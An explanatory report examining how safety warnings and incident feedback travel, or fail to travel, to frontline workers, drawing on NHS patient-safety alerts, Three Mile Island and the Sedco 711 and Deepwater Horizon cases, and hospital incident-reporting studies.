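# Whether Safety Information Reaches Frontline Workers in High-Hazard Industries

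## How safety information travels from a measurement to a worker's action

Oil platforms, nuclear power stations, airlines, chemical works and hospitals keep records of how safe they are. Workers file incident reports, inspectors note corroded pipes, instruments log pressures and temperatures, and managers survey staff on whether safety comes first. Much of this information goes to managers, safety departments and regulators. The workers who open the valves or give the drugs could often act on it sooner than anyone else, but a record can sit in a file for years without reaching them.

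Safety status information is any record of how safe a system is or has recently been, such as a test log showing that a pressure-relief valve stuck last month. A frontline worker is someone whose own actions operate, maintain or test the hazardous system, such as the technician who tests that valve. This definition excludes the plant manager, the safety adviser who keeps the log and the government inspector.

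A high-hazard industry is one where a failure in ordinary work can kill people, sometimes many at once, as in offshore oil production. Hospitals are included, though their failures mostly harm one patient at a time. Some of the best studies of how a safety message travels were done in hospitals.

A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its hazards would suggest. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, started from earlier studies of large organisations doing "complex, inherently hazardous, and highly technical tasks", which had mostly predicted spectacular failure. They studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme work their group had examined. According to *What do we really know about HROs*, the label began in the 1980s with the researchers' own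 view that certain high-risk organisations had run almost without error for long periods. The researchers studied units within larger organisations, according to *Organizing for Reliability*, such as a carrier's flight operations rather than the whole ship.

### Six steps

Between a stuck valve and a technician who does something about it, six things have to happen:

1. Someone, or some instrument, records the event or condition.
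2. Someone writes it up in a form that other people can use.
3. Someone sends the write-up to the crew concerned.
4. The worker opens it.
5. The worker understands it.
6. The worker uses it, so that it bears on what he or she actually does.

In the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's public health system, nurses feed some patients through a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose into the stomach. Sometimes the tube ends up in a lung. In February 2005 the National Patient Safety Agency, which monitored incidents in hospitals, issued an alert about misplaced tubes. The agency told staff to draw fluid up through the tube, test it with pH paper, and feed the patient only if the pH was 5.5 or below. It also told them to stop using the "whoosh test", in which a nurse blows air down the tube and listens for it. For the alert to work, somebody had to record the misplaced tubes, the agency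 had to write its advice, and each trust (an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services) had to pass it to the wards. Then a nurse had to open the alert, understand the 5.5 limit, and use the right paper at the bedside.

Some safety information is lost at the first step because harm is never recorded. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether their own systems had recorded harm that it had already identified in patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that of 266 events, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, while the other 16% were unclear. Staff had not regarded 46% of the missed events as harm. Among 48 captured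 events with enough information to judge, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to an improvement. The patients left hospital in October 2018, so the figures describe practice from several years ago.

A properly issued message can also stop at the third step. Lowson, Lankshear and colleagues (2007), in *A Multi-Method Study of the Uptake of Advice, Directives and Guidelines*, followed eleven NHS alerts into 41 organisations. One alert, from May 2005, concerned "needle free intravascular connectors", small devices for attaching syringes to a patient's drip, and warned that the instructions for many brands had changed. About 63% of the ward managers in the study used the connectors. But nurses called them bungs, venflons or bionectors, few recognised the official term, and most hospital trusts filed the alert as irrelevant. The researchers found only three trusts that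 had acted on it. Each box of 50 connectors contained one copy of the instructions, but the supply system delivered the connectors to wards without the box. The researchers found a copy on only one ward, where the staff had never heard of the alert.

Counting losses along a chain has a precedent in medicine. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* describes a "leaky pipe" of seven steps, from a clinician's awareness of research to a patient's sticking with the treatment. The idea goes back to Glasziou and Haynes, in *The paths from research to improved health outcomes*. The pipe starts with finished research, so it leaves out earlier losses, such as when a nurse never files a report.

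### Calculating reach

Reach is the share of the intended workers who receive, read, understand and use a piece of information. To include the events that nobody writes down, it helps to count in pairs, each joining one event with one worker who ought to know about it. Ten leaks at a refinery that each matter to twenty operators make 200 pairs. If staff record eight of the leaks, 160 pairs remain, and the first share is 160/200, or 0.8. If engineers write up six of those eight, 120 pairs remain, and the second share is 120/160, or 0.75. Carrying on down the list gives

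reach = s1 × s2 × s3 × s4 × s5 × s6

where each share counts only the pairs that passed the step before. For a single bulletin that somebody has already written, the first two shares equal 1 and only the workers matter.

The formula is exact even if the operators who open bulletins are also the ones most likely to understand them, because the top of each fraction is the bottom of the next and they cancel. It gives a wrong answer only when a fraction has the wrong denominator. Suppose 60 of 100 operators open a bulletin and 45 of those 60 understand it. The share for understanding is 45/60, or 0.75, and 0.6 × 0.75 gives the correct answer, 0.45. Using 45/100 instead would give 0.27. Figures from different studies usually have different denominators and come from different workplaces, so their product doesn't describe any actual workplace.

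The figures in this table are illustrative and come from no study.

| Six shares | Reach |
|---|---|
| All six at 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Five at 0.9, one at 0.3 | 0.18 |
| The weak step doubled to 0.6 | 0.35 |
| The weak step left at 0.3, one strong step raised to 1 | 0.20 |
| The weak step left at 0.3, all five strong steps raised to 1 | 0.30 |

Six steps can each have a respectable success rate and still lose nearly half the pairs between them. When one step is weak, doubling its success rate helps more than perfecting all the others. For example, paying for a better-looking bulletin when crews have no time to open it corresponds to the fourth row of the table.

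In practice, a change in one share can affect the others, so these calculations are useful for deciding where to look but not for forecasting. Sending more bulletins raises the third share and may lower the fourth and fifth. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) sent messages to clinicians in King County, Washington, and telephoned them five to ten days later. Each additional message per week from the local health department was associated with 41% lower odds of recalling the study's message correctly.

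Safety can also improve when a warning doesn't reach many of the workers. Strong potassium chloride solution can kill a patient if staff mistake it for salt solution or water, and in 2002 an NHS alert restricted it to intensive care and similar areas. Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, interviewed staff in 20 hospital trusts and searched the drug cupboards in 207 clinical areas. Only 30% of the junior doctors they interviewed knew about the alert, compared with 78% of the nurses. Yet they found the solution in only five of the 125 areas that weren't allowed to stock it, though this was not all due to the alert, because nearly all the trusts had taken some action before it came out. Removing the solution from an area prevents the mistake there whether or not staff have read the alert. The nasogastric alert couldn't work this way, because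 somebody has to do the test properly every time.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Senders and recipients can give very different accounts of whether a message arrived. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Communications with Health Care Providers* (Revere, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey in Kentucky during the early 2009 influenza outbreak. Of the local health departments that responded, 81% rated their ability to get information to clinicians as very good or excellent, but only 52% of physicians and 16% of pharmacists reported receiving any information about the outbreak from a local health department.

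Receivers' memories are also unreliable. In the King County study, interviewers asked some clinicians about a made-up topic before prompting them with the real one. Among those who then recalled the real topic, 28% had also said they recalled the fake one, so Baseman and colleagues could discount their answers. An ordinary workplace survey that asks "Did you read the bulletin?" has no such check, and workers who know they were supposed to read it have a reason to say yes.

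An access log records which account opened a file and when, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But it can't show whether the person read past the first line, and it misses a crew whose supervisor printed the file or read it aloud at the start of the shift. The same log can therefore overstate reading in one crew and understate it in another.

A signed acknowledgement shows that a worker had the document at hand and was willing to sign for it. It doesn't show that the worker understood it, and where a shift cannot start until everyone has signed, it may not even show that the worker read it. The NHS had a similar problem with whole organisations declaring alerts complete. AvMA (2011), a patients' charity, objected that the record relied entirely on self-declaration. *Safe in their hands* (Lankshear, Lowson and Saxby, 2008), a survey answered by 343 of 561 liaison officers, found that the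 officers who made the declarations mostly had no way of checking them and relied entirely on the word of other managers.

Knowledge tests measure the fifth step directly. Every acute hospital trust in the study by Lowson and colleagues claimed to have acted on the nasogastric alert. The researchers then asked ward staff, usually the sister or nurse in charge, what pH range made it safe to start a feed. Of the 130 who answered, 40 (31%) did not know and another five gave a range of 7 to 9, which is alkaline and unsafe, so 35% gave no safe answer. The report's summary gives almost 20%, and *Making patients safer* (Lankshear, Lowson and colleagues, 2008) gives almost 40% from the same project, so the exact figure is uncertain. All three figures conflict with records showing that every trust had acted on the alert.

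A test of memory can underestimate how many nurses check tubes correctly. Some nurses said that they would read the instructions on the pack, and a nurse who matches the colour of the paper against the chart on the container may do the test correctly without remembering the pH threshold. A correct answer also doesn't show that the nurse tests every tube on a busy night, or that she learned the threshold from the alert, so it is worth observing the wards as well. Two-thirds of the ward staff said that they used pH paper when inserting a tube, yet the researchers saw pH paper on only 36% of wards. In one trust, every ward displayed a policy that still recommended the whoosh test.

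Accident investigations give by far the most detailed accounts, because investigators can question everyone, read every email and establish that a particular warning stopped on a particular desk. But they miss warnings that arrived and prevented an accident, since these leave nothing to investigate. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 warnings get through and 100 do not, and that accidents follow two of the 900 and ten of the 100. Investigators will find failed communication in ten of the twelve accidents, or 83%, although only 10% of warnings failed. The 83% figure suggests that getting warnings through is worth a lot, but it is very little use for estimating how often they get lost. Investigators also know which document turned out to matter, whereas the worker had it in a pile with all the others.

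Experiments deal with the selection of cases by assigning messages at random, so a difference between groups can be attributed to the message or the way it was sent. However, the people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. In King County, 530 of 7,281 eligible clinicians enrolled, and these volunteers probably read more health messages than their colleagues do. Even so, correct recall ranged from 24% to 42% of those interviewed, depending on the message, though these figures may include the control group, which received no messages. The study measured whether clinicians remembered the messages rather than whether they used them. The finding about message overload did not come from random assignment, because the number of other messages clinicians received depended on which mailing lists they had joined and what the health department sent.

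Few studies follow one message through all six steps. In medicine, where one might expect the most, Revere and colleagues found 25 systems for sending emergency messages to clinicians. Nine had been evaluated, and only two evaluations described their methods in enough detail. They were surprised at how few studies had checked whether clinicians received, took in or acted on the US government's health alerts. One of the two more detailed evaluations covered faxes that asked doctors to test certain patients for Q fever, a bacterial infection. Testing rose compared with the same fortnight a year earlier. This is decent evidence that doctors used the message, but it doesn't show how many never saw the fax or how many saw it and did nothing.

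Lowson and colleagues come closest to tracing the whole path, using interviews, policy documents and ward inspections to study the same alerts. They started from alerts the agencies had already issued, so they did not measure the first two steps, and they had too many alerts to trace each one in full. Only about a third of the organisations they approached took part. All of those knew in advance which alerts the researchers would ask about, and senior managers at a few had been briefed before the visit, which probably makes the results look better than they would in an ordinary week. Some staff said an alert had reached them only in the past few weeks, years after it was issued.

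## Accident warnings and lessons sent to other crews

A crew that narrowly avoids an accident learns something that other crews with the same equipment need to know. It is usually hard to trace how far such a warning gets. Two warnings, one in nuclear power and one in offshore drilling, are exceptions. Both came before disasters that official commissions investigated in great detail, so it is fairly clear where each warning stopped.

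### The relief valve at Davis-Besse

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In a reactor of its type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high and should close once it drops. If the valve sticks open, the reactor loses water through it, much as it would through a small broken pipe.

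On 28 March 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island judged how much water the reactor held from the level in a tank called the pressurizer. This level is misleading when the leak is at the top of the tank, because water surges up towards the opening and the level rises while the reactor is losing water. The operators trusted the level, concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted.

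Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level in the pressurizer rose there too. The *Report Of The President's Commission*, by the presidential commission on the accident, often called the Kemeny Commission, treated the Davis-Besse incident as one of several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. It found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, had disregarded these warnings.

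About five months after the Davis-Besse incident, and 13 months before the accident, a senior engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that operators needed more precise instructions. The warning got lost within the company, and no such instructions reached the plants in time. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had also questioned how operators might respond. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, yet the company didn't tell its customers about these failures or highlight them in its own training programme.

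In terms of the six steps, people had recorded the event and written about it, but nobody had sent the message to a control room. Forwarding the engineer's memo to every operator would not have been enough, because an operator with alarms going off needs a rule about when to leave the emergency pumps running. Somebody had to write that rule, put it into each plant's procedures and train people to follow it. The President's Commission found that Three Mile Island's procedures for a loss of coolant and for running the pressurizer were inadequate in ways that could confuse operators or lead them to do the wrong thing.

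Senior staff didn't make up for the missing instructions. Managers and engineers at the plant also had trouble working out what was happening, and even after supervisors took charge, nobody fully recognised the damage to the core for a long time.

The commissioners thought the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. This is plausible, because the missing instruction concerned the mistake the operators later made. But it is not certain, because the operators would still have had to remember the rule under pressure and trust it over the level reading in front of them.

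### The near miss on Sedco 711

Babcock & Wilcox had to get its warning to other companies, while Transocean, a contractor that owned nearly 150 drilling rigs, only had to tell its own crews.

A crew drilling for oil keeps the well full of heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas below. At some stages the crew replaces the mud with seawater, which is much lighter. The well is then "underbalanced", and a barrier such as cement or a closed valve has to keep the oil and gas out. To check the barrier, the crew lowers the pressure above it and watches for flow. Drillers call this a negative pressure test, or an inflow test in the North Sea. Oil or gas entering the well is called a kick, and an uncontrolled escape is called a blowout.

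A crew can detect a kick by comparing what goes into the well with what comes out:

gain = volume returned − (pump strokes × volume per stroke)

If a crew pumps 500 barrels of fluid into a well and 540 come back, for example, the extra 40 probably came from the reservoir. This comparison works only if the crew measures all the returning fluid, which it normally does in tanks called pits. If the crew sends returning fluid overboard or empties other tanks into the same pits, it has to correct for this by hand or lose track of how much has come back.

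On 23 December 2009 the crew of Transocean's rig Sedco 711 was replacing mud with seawater in a well on Shell's Bardolino field, in the British North Sea. *Sedco 711*, an opinion article in the trade magazine *Offshore Engineer*, describes how a valve deep in the well failed after passing its tests. Mud came up over the rig floor and instruments detected gas. The crew brought the well under control by stopping the pumps and closing the blowout preventer, a stack of very large valves on top of the well. A *Wall Street Journal* account carried by Fox News (2015) adds that workers ran for the lifeboats while the drillers tried to regain control. Nobody was hurt, but the incident caused 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million.

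Four months later the crew of another Transocean rig, the Deepwater Horizon, was preparing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for temporary abandonment, which means sealing it so that the rig can leave and another can come back later. On 20 April 2010 the people in charge accepted a negative pressure test as a success, and the crew went on replacing mud with seawater. At about 9:08 p.m. they began sending the returning fluid overboard, bypassing the pits. At 9:30 they noticed an odd pressure reading, stopped the pumps and spent about ten minutes discussing it. Mud soon reached the rig floor. The first explosion came at about 9:49, and eleven workers died in the accident.

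The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling lists what the two crews had in common. Both underbalanced the well while replacing mud with seawater, and relaxed after a test they believed the well had passed. Both also worked in a way that made the pits hard to monitor, and attributed signs of a kick to other activity on the rig.

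The North Sea valve seems to have passed its test and failed later, whereas the Macondo test clearly showed a leak and BP's supervisors on the rig misread it. A warning that tested barriers can fail would have applied in both cases. But the Macondo crew also needed to know how to read the test, and they could have learned much less about that from the North Sea incident.

### Whether the Deepwater Horizon crew was warned

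Transocean sent out the lessons of the near miss. In March 2010 it held a conference call with a slide presentation, in which it warned that tested barriers can fail and that the successful test had "blinkered" the crew's view of the risk. On 5 April it issued an advisory about changes to its Well Control Handbook, and on 14 April it issued another that described the incident and its causes at greater length.

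Accounts conflict on who received these warnings. According to Fox News, the Deepwater Horizon crew "was warned" by the 5 April advisory, and Transocean executives held calls with managers across the fleet. Offshore Engineer reports that Transocean told a British parliamentary committee in December 2010 that it had issued the 5 April advisory to all its installations. Yet *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, states that, according to Transocean, neither the presentation nor "this advisory" reached the crew.

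Most of the conflict disappears once the two advisories are separated. The commission was writing about the advisory of 14 April, and the newspaper about the one of 5 April. The commission's Chief Counsel looked into both:

| Message | Where Transocean sent it | What reached the Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March call and slides | Toolpushers (drilling supervisors) in the North Sea | The rig was not on the call |
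| Advisory of 5 April | An online document platform open to the whole fleet | The crew could have opened it, but nobody alerted them to it |
| Advisory of 14 April | North Sea personnel only | No evidence that anyone saw it |

So Transocean could say it had issued the 5 April advisory to every rig even if the crew knew nothing about it. The newspaper claims the crew was warned, but this evidence does not establish that. The two accounts do disagree about the calls. The Chief Counsel's is probably better, because his team could draw on sworn testimony and interviews with the company as well as internal documents.

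The evidence that nobody on the rig read the 5 April advisory is also limited. It consists of testimony from Transocean managers and an interview with the rig's senior toolpusher, and the Chief Counsel's team cites no log of who opened the file. The first explosion probably killed the men on the rig floor at once, so investigators could not ask the workers who most needed the advisory whether they had read it. One of them may have done so, but with no alert, he would have had to look for it himself.

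He would also have had to see that it applied to him. Transocean limited the 5 April changes to the handbook's section on completion, the stage when a crew fits out a drilled well for production. The 14 April advisory's title referred to a loss of well control during "upper completion", and Transocean's operations manager for the Gulf of Mexico admitted that people involved in drilling might not read something with that label. Similarly, most hospital trusts filed the NHS alert on needle-free connectors as irrelevant because few nurses recognised the official term.

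The warning was also slow. Transocean issued its first advisory 103 days after the near miss and 15 days before the blowout. The National Commission found the language of the 14 April advisory less pointed than that of the slides presented to North Sea supervisors in March.

Other ways of getting the lessons to crews in the Gulf of Mexico worked no better. Shell reported the incident to the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, which wrote to Shell about its responsibilities and was satisfied with the corrective actions. According to Offshore Engineer, neither Shell nor the regulator published any details, and the incident seems to have become public only in August 2010. The article is openly hostile to the regulator, but the Chief Counsel's team also concluded that oil companies did not systematically share incident reports with each other. This mattered at Macondo because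 the supervisors who directed the test worked for BP rather than Transocean.

### Transocean's reply

Transocean has argued that the North Sea incident was irrelevant to Macondo because it happened during completion, in a different sea, and the barrier that failed was a mechanical valve rather than cement. Company representatives told the Chief Counsel's team that drilling and completion were as different as apples and oranges. The National Commission called the differences "largely cosmetic", and its view is hard to dispute on the main point. Gas enters an underbalanced well in the same way whichever barrier has failed, and a crew that isn't measuring the returning fluid will miss it in either location.

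The company also argued that it did not need to alert the crew because the advisory only restated good practice they already knew. This is hard to reconcile with the first argument, since good practice for every crew would be relevant to this one. It also conflicts with slides in which Transocean acknowledged that its well control manual did not adequately cover this kind of operation.

The Chief Counsel's team answered by pointing to the five things that the 5 April advisory required a crew to identify:

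- the volumes to be pumped
- the planned pumping rates
- the position of the boundary between the fluids at all times
- the resulting pressures in the well
- the point at which the well would become underbalanced

The team found no evidence that the crew did any of these on 20 April. When asked, Paul Johnson, Transocean's manager for the rig, said he had not known that day that monitoring the displaced volume alone was inadequate. This is good evidence against the claim that everybody already knew, but weaker evidence about what the drillers knew, because Johnson was a manager and people often know a rule without following it.

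### Whether reading the warning would have helped

The National Commission thought events "may have unfolded very differently" if the crew had known about the near miss and trained on its lessons. Nobody can test this, but an event on the same well six weeks earlier was close to a test.

On 8 March 2010 the Macondo well took a kick during drilling, and about 30 minutes passed before the signs were obvious enough for anyone to act. The drill pipe stuck, and BP had to cut it and drill around the blockage. Three of the drilling crew on duty, and the technician monitoring the well data, were also on duty on 20 April. Within ten days of the kick, BP sent its lessons to its Gulf of Mexico drilling and completion staff, asking them to watch all the relevant data, talk as soon as any indicator changed, and accept some false alarms. John Guide, who led BP's team for the well, told the BP supervisors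 on the rig to "up their game" and also spoke to the contractors' staff.

Unlike the North Sea warning, this one came quickly and partly in person, and it concerned the crew's own well. Yet Guide conceded afterwards that the extra attentiveness had lasted only until the negative pressure test. When the odd pressure appeared on the last evening, the drillers discussed it among themselves. They did not tell the technician monitoring the data, their own senior staff or BP's supervisor, although BP had asked people in March for almost exactly that kind of reporting.

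According to the Chief Counsel's team, these lessons failed because BP's efforts concentrated on monitoring during drilling and neglected the work at the end of a well. The crew had some reason to relax at that stage. In a 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf of Mexico, only one was associated with abandoning a well. The North Sea advisories specifically addressed the belief that a tested well is safe, so they might have worked where a general call for vigilance did not.

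But that belief could also have made the crew ignore a warning. BP's engineers on shore knew that the cement job at Macondo was unusually risky and did not stress this to the crew. The Chief Counsel's team criticised the engineers for this, but thought that the crew would probably have dismissed such a warning anyway once the test had apparently succeeded. A bulletin about someone else's well would probably not have been much more effective if the crew had only read it.

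The five requirements in the 5 April advisory were more likely to work, provided that somebody enforced them. A crew that has written down the expected volumes and pressures beforehand can compare the readings with them instead of relying on feeling alert. On 20 April nobody had done this planning, and the rig's displays did not do the calculations automatically. To enforce the requirements, Transocean would have had to make the plan a condition of starting the pumps, rather than just post a document.

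## Replies to workers who report incidents

Incident reports start with workers, unlike Transocean's advisories, which went from the company to its rigs. A worker writes down what went wrong and someone more senior decides what to do about it, but the worker may never hear the decision. Most research on this comes from hospitals, where staff report everything from a missing form to a death.

### From the form to a reply

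Suppose a nurse in an English hospital finds a patient who has slid off a chair with no armrests. The nurse reports the fall by filling in a form in the hospital's reporting software. *Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals* (Mahajan, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 73 staff at one NHS hospital, most of whom said that this took at least ten minutes.

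Somebody then has to decide how much investigation the fall deserves. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how the NHS in England handled incidents before it adopted a new national framework, published in 2022. In one study, an endoscopy department sorted 73 incidents by how closely it would investigate them. Six got a full root cause analysis (a structured search for the conditions behind an event), twelve got a shortened version, and two got a structured review. The endoscopy lead examined the other 53. If the nurse's hospital works similarly, her report will probably end up with one senior colleague.

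Many more people handle a serious incident. At a mental health trust in the same review, the head of investigations decided whether to investigate. An investigator then read the patient's notes, interviewed staff and wrote a report with recommendations. The clinical director, a serious incidents group and the commissioners (the bodies that pay for NHS care) all had to approve the report before the trust closed the case. The trust sent the final report to the people involved, such as the patient's family and the coroner, and staff heard the findings in team meetings.

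Simpler cases can also take weeks. At another trust, staff took an average of 3.5 days to report a radiation incident in CT scanning, and the trust took a further 17.9 days to close the investigation. By then the nurse in the example would have worked many more shifts beside the same chairs. A hospital can also complete its investigation without writing to her.

If she does hear something, it could be any of four things:

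- An acknowledgement confirms that her report arrived.
- A reply on the individual case explains what the hospital found out about this fall and what it will do, even if it has decided to do nothing.
- A general bulletin passes on lessons from many incidents to all staff, whether or not they have reported anything.
- A visible change is something she can see in her own work, such as chairs with armrests.

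Software can send an acknowledgement, but the message contains no safety information. A bulletin can warn staff who have never seen a patient fall from one of these chairs, though the nurse may not recognise her own report in it. New chairs protect patients even if nobody reads anything, just as removing potassium chloride from the wards did. But if the hospital puts the first new chairs on a different ward, the nurse will see no change and may conclude that nobody acted on her report, which only a reply about the incident would correct.

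Protecting reporters' identities can make it hard to reply to them. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme for US civil aviation. Its staff send a date-stamped strip from the form back to the pilot as proof that the report arrived, and they publish lessons in a monthly bulletin, *Callback*. Once they have returned the strip, they no longer know who filed the report, so they can't write to the pilot later about what came of it. A hospital that keeps names can do this, but its staff may be less open in their reports. Staff of an English maternity service told interviewers that they were less open, particularly about colleagues' behaviour, because the reporting system was not anonymous (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, *Beyond the report*, 2026).

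### How many workers get a reply

The NHS Staff Survey in England is by far the largest source of figures. According to Picker, the charity that coordinates it, 238 organisations invited 1.5 million staff in autumn 2025 and 766,285 (49%) responded. All NHS trusts must take part.

Patient Safety Learning (2026), a campaigning organisation, reports that 38.98% of respondents did not agree that staff get feedback about changes made in response to reported errors, near misses and incidents. That is about 284,000 of the 729,423 respondents it counts, a total somewhat below Picker's figure, perhaps because some people skipped these questions.

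"Did not agree" includes people who gave a neutral answer, so fewer than 38.98% said that they get no such feedback. Neutral answers can make a big difference. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, a survey of cancer staff, 33.6% agreed that they never got feedback after reporting an incident, 33.6% disagreed and 32.7% were neutral. Counting the neutral answers as a lack of feedback would raise the share of staff without it from about a third to about two-thirds.

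The NHS figure is also weak evidence of whether individual reporters get replies. A nurse who reads about changes in a newsletter could reasonably agree that staff get feedback, even if nobody has ever replied to her own reports. Staff who have never filed a report can answer too, and the respondents include porters, managers and office staff as well as people who treat patients.

In the survey, 86.16% of respondents said that their organisation encourages them to report incidents, but only 67.3% said that it acts to stop the same thing happening again, and about 61% agreed that staff get feedback on changes. So many staff believe that their employer wants reports but don't agree that it tells them what changed. The share who said that their organisation acts ranged from 54.79% in ambulance trusts to 75.91% in community trusts.

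Replies on individual cases seem to be much rarer. Louch and colleagues cite a finding that only 28% of staff who had filed a report received feedback. The figure comes from *Barriers to staff reporting adverse incidents in NHS hospitals* (Bovis and colleagues, 2018), a questionnaire survey of 267 staff at five hospitals (a major trauma centre, an orthopaedic unit for planned surgery and three district general hospitals). More than half were doctors. A third of the staff had never reported an incident, so the 28% is roughly 50 people out of 180. This is decent evidence of a problem in those five hospitals, but a poor basis for an estimate about the whole NHS.

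In the same study, 33% of reporters felt that the main problem had been resolved, while 28% had received feedback. Some must therefore have thought the problem was fixed without getting a reply, presumably because they could see the change for themselves. However, 60% had noticed similar incidents happening again.

Mahajan and colleagues got a similar result in September 2025. About a fifth of their respondents said they consistently received feedback, and many said they never had. The sample was small and made up of volunteers who saw the link in places such as WhatsApp groups and governance forums, so staff with a grievance about the system may have been more likely to answer.

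### Where replies stop

Some incident reports get no reply from the manager who is supposed to write one. *Acting between guidelines and reality* (Hedsköld, Andreen Sachs and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews conducted in 2013 with eight first-line managers of Swedish intensive care units. The managers wanted to write back to every employee who filed a report and tell everyone else about the outcome at staff meetings. But they had too many reports to do this for all of them, so they left those they considered minor unattended. They generally saw this as a failure.

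One of these managers did describe a plan to improve feedback. The manager's unit had scored poorly on feedback about incident reports in the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, a questionnaire developed by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The hospital's chief medical officer insisted that units use their results to draw up improvement plans. None of the other managers mentioned similar pressure from senior management.

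When minor reports go unanswered, which is understandable, near misses are affected most because by definition they did no serious harm. Yet these are also the reports that could prevent an accident before anyone gets hurt. Staff notice missing feedback even in units that take feedback seriously. In a children's intensive care unit in Rotterdam, a team analyses the reports every month and shares the lessons in a newsletter. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring patient safety culture and opportunities for improvement* (Autar, van den Bos-Boon and colleagues, 2025) still wanted to hear more about what came of their reports, and one asked for news of "the little things" as well as the big ones.

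Other hospitals discuss the outcome of a report at a meeting that the worker who filed it doesn't attend. *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 focus groups with 123 staff at three public hospitals in South Africa. Staff fill in a paper form, and somebody else enters it into a national electronic system. In one hospital, only the quality assurance manager had the password. A few cases go on to a patient safety group, but mostly senior doctors attend its meetings, and a junior doctor said that people who filed reports rarely heard what happened afterwards. Managers said they had no training in responding to errors and no clear strategy for it.

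In the same hospitals, enrolled nurses and nursing assistants, who rank below professional nurses, were often the first to see an incident but were not allowed to fill in the report form. One manager said this was because a report could end up in court and an assistant's account would not be comprehensive enough. Physiotherapists and occupational therapists usually left the form to the nurses. So even if these hospitals replied to every reporter, many of the people who saw an incident would hear nothing unless the reporter passed the reply on.

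A reply can also be of little use. The maternity service studied by Beecham and colleagues sent information back to staff through email alerts, safety briefings and governance meetings. But some of the 14 clinicians complained of stock answers such as "we are recruiting", which didn't deal with the problem they had raised. A midwife said she often wrote recommendations in the space provided on the form and couldn't recall ever getting a response. Staff also found it harder to follow what had happened to older incidents after the hospital moved to new reporting software.

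Beecham and colleagues suggest replying at three levels. The person who reported the incident would get an acknowledgement and a summary of what colleagues had learned locally, teams would discuss common themes at their regular meetings, and the hospital would announce the improvements it had made. This approach would be more realistic than asking one manager to write a full answer to everyone, but the researchers did not test it.

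All these interviews are better evidence of how replies get lost than of how often this happens. The maternity clinicians, for example, had answered an advertisement for people who wanted to share their experiences of reporting.

### Whether missing replies reduce reporting

Many workers say that people stop filing reports if nobody answers them. In a study by Bovis and colleagues, 41% of staff said they had chosen not to report an incident because of a poor response to earlier reports. These staff were more likely than the others to have received no feedback (p = 0.03). In a survey of hospital staff in Kuwait, *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31.3% said the lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting, and 30.3% said the same of long, complicated forms.

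However, workers give other reasons for not reporting, and some come up more often. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of 110 articles, counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of the consequences came up most often, with 161 mentions, ahead of the reporting process with 110. Counting mentions in articles can't show how many workers each barrier stops. But fear was also common in the survey of cancer staff, where 60.7% said they didn't want to get into trouble, compared with 33.6% who said they never got feedback.

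Workers' accounts of their own behaviour may also be unreliable. Blaming the hospital's silence is more comfortable than admitting to not bothering, and some workers who complain about silence still file reports. A doctor in the South African study had filled in "hundreds" of reports and said that nothing had changed, yet was still reporting the same incidents three years later. This doctor had lost motivation, but complained mainly that nobody had fixed the problems, which a reply would not have done.

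Workers often don't report because they haven't noticed an incident, which has little to do with the replies they get. *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments* includes 46 staff who had filed no report in the previous six months. Of these, 34 said they hadn't noticed any incident, and only one had chosen not to report. Staff in the US inspector general's study also often failed to recognise harm. Good replies might help a little by teaching staff what counts as an incident.

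Actual counts of reports give the claim a little support. Howell and colleagues, in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, compared reporting rates at 148 NHS hospital trusts, covering almost 5.9 million reports, with staff answers in the NHS Staff Survey. Trusts where more staff said they got feedback on changes tended to have higher reporting rates, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.02). Differences in feedback therefore statistically account for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in reporting rates between trusts. The correlation with encouraging staff to report was slightly higher, at 0.26.

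Even this weak link may not mean that feedback causes staff to report more. A well-run trust might both answer its staff and make reporting easy, and a trust that receives more reports has more changes to tell staff about. Some hospital departments have seen reports increase after they started newsletters or discussed incidents at monthly meetings. This is more direct evidence, but a newsletter also reminds staff to report, which could itself explain the increase.

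A further difficulty is that the number of reports depends on two things:

reports filed = incidents × share of incidents reported

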